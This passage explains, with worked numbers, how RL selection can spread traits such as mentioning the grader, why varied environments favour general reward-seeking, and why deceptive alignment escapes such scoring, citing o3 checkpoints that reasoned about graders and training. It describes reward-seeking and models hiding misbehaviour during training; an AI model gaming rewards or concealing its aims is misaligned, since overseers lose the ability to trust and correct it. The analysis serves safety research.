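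Suppose that half of a model's answers to a coding task are correct, and that 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones mention the grader. Overall, 40% of answers have this trait. A training step then raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 60%, so ω is 1.2 for correct answers and 0.8 for wrong ones. The share that mentions the grader rises to 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%, or 44%. The covariance gives the same four-point increase. The trait spread because it was more common in correct answers, even though the grader never rewarded it. If it had been equally common in correct and wrong answers, the same rewards would have left its share at 40%.

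The equation is an identity, so it holds exactly for any training step. To predict anything with it, researchers also need a theory of what determines ω. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose 1,000 training steps are spread evenly over 100 environments, and each step multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1.02. A trick that works in only one environment gets ten of these steps, which raise its odds by 22%, while a strategy that works everywhere gets all 1,000, which multiply its odds by about 400 million. The general strategy could start out a million times less likely than the tricks and still overtake them. In the toy model, too, enough variety in the environments makes up for a low starting probability.

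A selection model can address how often a behaviour will arise, because it describes what a particular training process tends to produce. A security proof can't do this, because it has to cover the worst network an attacker could build. But the selection model can only track traits that someone has named and can score. A deceptively aligned model would not misbehave in any training answer, so the misbehaviour's score s and the covariance would both be 0 at every step, however strongly training favoured the reasoning behind the misbehaviour.

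Researchers would have to score that reasoning instead. In the o3 run, two checkpoints wrote explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, so explicit mentions can be counted. But OpenAI reports that by the end of RL aimed at capabilities, some models' reasoning about tests and rewards had become so elaborate that its researchers struggled to answer even simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was in training.
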